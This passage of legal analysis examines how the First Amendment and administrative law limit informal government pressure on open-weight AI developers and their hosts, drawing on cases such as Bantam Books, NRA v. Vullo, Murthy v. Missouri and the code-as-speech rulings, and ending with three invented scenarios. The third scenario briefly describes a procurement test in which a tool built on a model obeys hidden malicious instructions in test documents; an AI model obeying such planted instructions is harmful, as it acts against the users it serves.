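The Supreme Court distinguished persuasion from coercion in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered harmful to young people. In its notices, the commission pointed out that it could recommend prosecution and that the local police had the lists. A police officer then visited to check what the distributor had done, and the distributor stopped circulating the books. The commission said it was only giving advice, and it had no power to punish anyone itself. The Court held that the commission had still censored the publishers, because the distributor reasonably understood the notices as threats.

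In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (Sotomayor, 2024), the Court applied the same rule to Maria Vullo, who had regulated insurers and banks for New York State. The NRA, a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance, some of which broke New York law. The NRA alleged that after a 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Vullo pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns.

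Lower courts commonly weigh four factors in such cases, and the NRA had allegations to offer on each.

| What courts consider | What the NRA alleged |
|---|---|
| The official's words and tone | Letters on official letterhead urged insurers and banks to manage the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA |
| The official's authority | Vullo could investigate insurers, bring civil charges and refer cases for prosecution |
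| How the target understood the message | The insurance market Lloyd's agreed at a meeting with Vullo to reduce its NRA business |
| Any threat of consequences | Vullo offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups |

A federal appeals court had found the letters polite and the meeting part of Vullo's normal work. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the appeals court had judged each event separately and the allegations described a threat when read together. The justices treated Vullo's offer of leniency as no different from a threat to prosecute. They also held that it was no defence that the insurance was unlawful, because Vullo could enforce insurance law but not in order to silence the NRA.

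None of the four factors decides a case by itself, and Justice Neil Gorsuch warned lower courts against treating them as a checklist. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that coercion alone doesn't violate the First Amendment. An official who forces a bookseller to withdraw a book is censoring speech, because the bookseller distributes it. If the official instead forces an insurer to drop a customer, that is closer to retaliation, and the customer must show that its speech was the reason.

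That distinction affects which claim an open-weight developer can bring. If weights are speech, a site that offers them for download resembles the bookseller. A company that rents computing power to the developer is more like the insurer.

The NRA's victory did not get it any money from Vullo. In 2025 the appeals court dismissed the NRA's claim because she had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

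### Cutting off Backpage's payments

Officials who can't close a website may pressure the companies that serve it. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to end adult ads on the classified ads site Backpage.com. He wrote to Visa and MasterCard demanding that they stop allowing their cards to be used to buy ads on sites like Backpage. Both agreed and stopped processing payments for all of Backpage's ads, including those that weren't for adult services, according to WILMAP's *Backpage.com, LLC v Thomas J. Dart, Sheriff of Cook County*.

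The district judge refused to intervene, but the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for Backpage. MediaPost's *Sheriff Can't 'Throttle' Backpage By Threatening Credit Card Companies* reports that Judge Richard Posner accepted that Dart could denounce the site "to his heart's content" as a private citizen and express his distaste for it even as sheriff. But Dart had signed the letter as sheriff and asked each company to name a contact within a week. Techdirt quotes Posner's conclusion that Dart had designed the letter to compel the companies to act.

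A Visa executive denied that the company had felt threatened. Posner gave the denial little weight because an executive was unlikely to admit being afraid of a sheriff. His reasoning would help a developer whose host insists that it removed a model for its own reasons. Amazon made the same claim about dropping WikiLeaks, as did Apple about removing ICEBlock. The developer would still need evidence of what the official said.

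In an order that EFF reproduced, the court barred Dart from any action, "formal or informal", to coerce or threaten companies into denying Backpage financial services. Federal authorities could still prosecute, and in 2018 they seized the site and brought criminal charges against people who had run it. Those defendants could then contest the evidence in court.

### Why these cases are hard to bring

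Backpage had a letter as evidence, but the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* had to work out which of thousands of decisions by social media companies were caused by officials. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued dozens of federal officials for urging platforms to act against posts about COVID-19 and elections. Lower courts found that officials had gone too far and ordered them to stop.

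In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that order 6–3 without deciding whether anyone had coerced the platforms. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy.

The plaintiffs had difficulty proving causation because the platforms had their own rules against false claims. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, had the strongest evidence of any plaintiff, but Facebook had begun restricting her posts before most of its contacts with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The justices wanted proof that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed a plaintiff's posts on that topic.

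The plaintiffs also had to show that the harm was likely to happen again, because they wanted an order about officials' future conduct. By the time Hines sued in 2022, officials were contacting the platforms much less often. Even if a court ordered the officials to stop, the platforms could keep the same rules.

The need to show future harm is a particular problem in suits against federal officials. The NRA could seek damages from Vullo because Congress has allowed people to sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights, but it has passed no equivalent law for federal officials. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people claim damages for First Amendment retaliation directly under the Constitution. If a Commerce Department official makes only one threatening call, a developer may have a good case that the call was unlawful but no useful remedy.

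The *Murthy* litigation ended in a settlement, which the parties signed on 23 March 2026. The *Consent Decree*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the cybersecurity agency CISA from threatening social media companies over the plaintiffs' protected posts. It lasts ten years and covers Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. Officials may still tell those companies that a post is wrong. If they break the agreement, the judge can only order them to retract what they said and declare it void.

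Judge Terry Doughty approved the deal that week, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026), which also quotes a critic who called the deal's concessions "decorative". The agreement includes CISA, which helped publish the September advisory on distillation, but it protects only the plaintiffs' social media posts, and a model developer can't enforce it.

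The Trump administration presented the settlement as proof of censorship under President Biden. Renée DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, replies that no court found this and that the agreement disclaims any admission. By 2026 the government's lawyers had a political reason to accept the plaintiffs' account. Because a settlement sets no precedent, the next court to hear a case about informal pressure will have to rely on *Vullo* and *Murthy*.

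### Source code and model weights

The argument that weights are speech comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. They did not decide whether the same was true of object code, the version a computer runs. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place.

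In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

Supporters of open models make a similar argument about weights. The Abundance Institute told NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment constrains the government's ability to limit the publication and use of open models. Engineers do learn from one another's weights by comparing models, taking them apart and building new ones from them, and no written description of a model is as exact as the model itself.

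Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that this misunderstands the encryption cases. He says source code is written for people as well as computers, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't read, and their main use is to make a machine do something. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that kicking someone in the shins is an effective way to communicate the idea of kicking someone in the shins, but that doesn't make the kick speech.

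Rozenshtein allows for some exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, and a developer might publish weights mainly as a political protest. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also concludes that releasing weights is conduct rather than speech.

The case law is less favourable to Rozenshtein than he suggests when he writes that courts have avoided treating object code as protected. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a program that unlocked DVDs, the appeals court in New York treated both source and object code as covered by the First Amendment when programmers share them with one another. Some researchers also study weights to learn how a model works, and they need computers to do so, just as astronomers need computers to interpret the data they share.

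The most relevant recent ruling concerns Defense Distributed, the group that published the Liberator gun files. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to give unlicensed residents files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause wrote for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code. Anyone who claims First Amendment protection for code must show that the particular use of the code expresses or communicates an idea.

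The court did not decide whether gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed had not explained what its files did or communicated and had declined a chance to add those details. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, overstates the ruling by describing it as holding that pure code is unprotected. Judge Krause listed several questions for future cases, and the likely answers for an ordinary open-weight release are mixed.

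| What the court would ask | A chat model that a company posts for download |
|---|---|
| What kind of code is it? | Numbers that people can't read directly |
| How do people use it? | Mostly to run the model, sometimes to study or change it |
| Who communicates with whom? | The developer with other engineers, and the user with a machine |
| What is it for? | Mainly producing answers |
| What does it communicate? | Little without analysis; the paper published with it explains much more |

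A company with a commercial chatbot would probably struggle to meet this test. The Allen Institute for AI has a better argument for its OLMo models, because it also publishes versions saved during training so that researchers can study how a model learns. Any developer's technical paper has much stronger protection than its weights, so an official who demanded that a company withdraw both would have a weaker case for withdrawing the paper.

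The Philadelphia court's ruling doesn't bind the courts that decided *Junger* and *Corley*. Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to resolve the disagreement, and the Court requested a response from New Jersey by 26 October. Edwards notes that a single justice can request a response, so the request doesn't mean the Court will take the case.

Whether a model's answers are speech is a separate question. Lyons reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) that the first court to consider it was "not prepared" to say yes at an early stage of the case, which then settled. Lyons thinks many answers are protected, and TechFreedom takes the same view in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). If they are right, a writer who uses an open-weight model could argue that a ban on the model burdens the writer's own speech. In 1983 the Supreme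 Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, so a restriction on the tools of speech can violate the First Amendment.

Even if a court agrees that weights are speech, the developer could still lose. Code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and courts have usually applied intermediate scrutiny to rules aimed at those functions. The government must have an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The ban on sharing software that unlocks DVDs survived that test in *Corley*. A narrow rule against publishing a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus might also survive, but a ban on every Chinese model would be harder to defend.

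### What the government can demand as a buyer

The government may choose its suppliers and describe what it wants from them. In *Vast procurement powers of US on display*, Hughes (2025) observes that President Trump's order against "woke AI" tests the limits of this freedom by using federal purchasing to target certain kinds of speech.

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government can't require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled what the groups said outside the federally funded programme. A condition on how they spent the federal money itself would have been acceptable.

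An agency can therefore require that the model it buys answer political questions neutrally. It probably can't require the developer to make its publicly released weights neutral too, or to stop campaigning for state AI laws. If a small developer changed its public release to avoid maintaining two versions, a court probably wouldn't hold the government responsible unless officials had demanded the change.

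The government also can't punish its contractors for criticism. Keen Umbehr, who hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas, lost his contract after criticising the county's commissioners. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors like him, though a court must weigh their rights against the government's interests as a customer. The Court left open whether the same protection applies to companies bidding for their first contract, as many open-weight start-ups are.

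To prove First Amendment retaliation, a contractor must first show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. Officials can then win by proving they would have taken the same action without the speech. In the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the judge called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and the district court later found retaliation on the full record. Similar reasoning protected Media Matters from the FTC's demand for documents.

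A developer that officials punish for opposing the administration's AI policy can bring this kind of claim even if a court decides that model weights aren't speech. The NRA's insurance policies weren't speech either, but the NRA could still claim that Vullo had targeted them because of its views.

### Why foreign developers have weaker claims

In 2020 the dispute over HIV funding returned to the Supreme Court, which held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Moonshot's head office in Beijing therefore can't use the First Amendment to challenge an American official's threat, even if model weights count as speech.

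A subsidiary in the United States has constitutional rights of its own, but it may still lose in court. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose American distribution. The justices relied on the risk that China could obtain data on some 170 million American users. That reason would be much less convincing for a Chinese model running on an American company's own servers.

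American hosts and users are in a better position because they can assert their own rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court held that the law violated the American recipients' rights, whatever rights the foreign senders had.

*Murthy* limits who can use this argument, because the decision requires a listener to have a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. A company that has built a product on a hosted version of Kimi might have one, but someone who merely wants Kimi to remain available probably does not. Airbnb, which runs Qwen on its own servers, might have no injury to sue over until an official tried to stop it. Any of these plaintiffs would also have to persuade the court that weights are speech, or that they need the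 weights for their own speech.

A Chinese developer's best claims usually come from statutes. DeepSeek could challenge its exclusion order under FASCSA without relying on the First Amendment. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi used the APA to block the Pentagon from listing it as a Chinese military company, after a judge found the Pentagon's evidence and explanation inadequate. The Pentagon then dropped the listing. But in 2025 another judge upheld the Pentagon's listing of the Chinese sensor maker Hesai.

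### When guidance becomes a rule

To create a binding rule, an agency must usually publish a proposal, invite comments, explain its final decision and wait 30 days before the rule takes effect. The APA exempts policy statements and documents that explain existing law, so agencies can issue those much faster, but they can't use them to impose new duties. The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy therefore wouldn't bind developers by itself.

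Courts look at how an agency uses a document as well as what the agency calls it. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit set aside the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on monitoring air pollution. State officials had to follow the guidance when they wrote permits, so the court treated it as a rule, which the agency had unlawfully issued without inviting comments.

The voluntary review framework could face the same objection. The president's order lets developers skip a review, but if Commerce refused export licences to every developer that did so, those developers could argue that the review had become mandatory. The framework's secrecy would create another problem. Under the APA, an agency can't hold people to a rule that it should have published but didn't, unless they actually knew the terms. A start-up that wasn't invited to the August briefings would have a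 better argument than OpenAI and the other companies that officials briefed, because those companies might have known enough about the terms.

A public warning is much harder to challenge. The APA generally allows suits only over final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit rejected a challenge by respirator makers to a guide in which federal agencies recommended other types for asbestos work. The guide may have reduced their sales, but it didn't require anyone to do anything. A developer that lost customers after a poor CAISI evaluation would probably lose in court for the same reason.

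Several of the government's most useful powers also fall partly or wholly outside the APA. The president isn't an "agency" under the act, although the departments that carry out presidential orders are. The usual rulemaking procedure doesn't apply to contracts, though a separate procurement statute generally requires agencies to publish significant purchasing policies for comment. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from APA procedure and review. To challenge a letter like the one Anthropic got in June 2026, a developer would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it had explained its decision badly.

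### Three invented cases

Suppose Larkspur, an invented American start-up, publishes the weights of a capable model. The Commerce Secretary calls the release "reckless" in a speech and says he hopes companies will choose something safer. Two banks stop using the model.

The speech is lawful because the secretary hasn't linked his words to any punishment, although his great power over technology companies makes them more intimidating than a senator's. Larkspur can't challenge the speech under the APA either, because a speech isn't final agency action. Even if the secretary had made a false accusation, Larkspur couldn't win damages from the government, which has kept its immunity from libel and slander suits. The answer would change if he had added that Commerce would remember who hosted the model when it reviewed export licences.

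In the second case, a Homeland Security official calls Northgate, a fictional American company that hosts Larkspur's model. The official asks Northgate to take the model down and mentions that the company's $40 million contract with the department is up for renewal in March. Northgate removes the model that afternoon.

The call looks coercive even if the official was friendly throughout. The official had influence over the contract and mentioned it for no obvious reason, and Northgate reacted at once. Mentioning the contract would have been natural if the official had asked Northgate to remove the model only from the department's own systems, but the request covered every customer.

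Larkspur would then have to connect the threat to speech. If the court treats weights as speech, the case is close to *Bantam Books*. If it doesn't, Larkspur needs evidence that the official wanted to punish something the company had said, such as an article criticising the department. An official who sincerely thought the model was dangerous might not have violated the First Amendment, even though no statute authorised that official to order the removal.

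Larkspur may also never learn about the call, because Northgate wants its contract renewed and has little reason to disclose it. If an employee reveals the call, Larkspur has one advantage over the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because the renewal is still months away and the threat is therefore continuing, so a court order could help. Northgate might restore the model once the official could no longer threaten its contract, but the court couldn't force Northgate to do so.

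If the model had come from Moonshot, the developer would have no First Amendment claim. Northgate could sue in its own name but would risk annoying its customer. The most likely plaintiff would be an American business that had built its product on Northgate's hosted version and could show its losses from the removal.

In the third case, the Department of Agriculture is choosing a document-search tool. It tests one built on Larkspur's model and finds that it obeys hidden malicious instructions in 30 percent of test documents, compared with 5 percent for a competitor's tool. The department buys the competitor's tool and records the test results as its reason.

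This is an ordinary purchasing decision. The losing vendor can protest to GAO, Congress's audit office, but it would have to show that the department tested the tools unreasonably or broke the rules of the competition. Larkspur couldn't protest, because it didn't make the bid.

Suppose the vendor later obtains an email in which an official complains that Larkspur has been attacking the department in the press. The email is evidence of retaliation, but the department would probably still win, because it could show that it would have rejected a tool with a 30 percent failure rate anyway. The department's defence would be much weaker if it had run the test only after Larkspur complained.

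The department's decision covers one purchase, and the test results are enough to support it. If the department told other agencies and its contractors to avoid Larkspur altogether, it would also need to use a formal procedure, such as the one under FASCSA.
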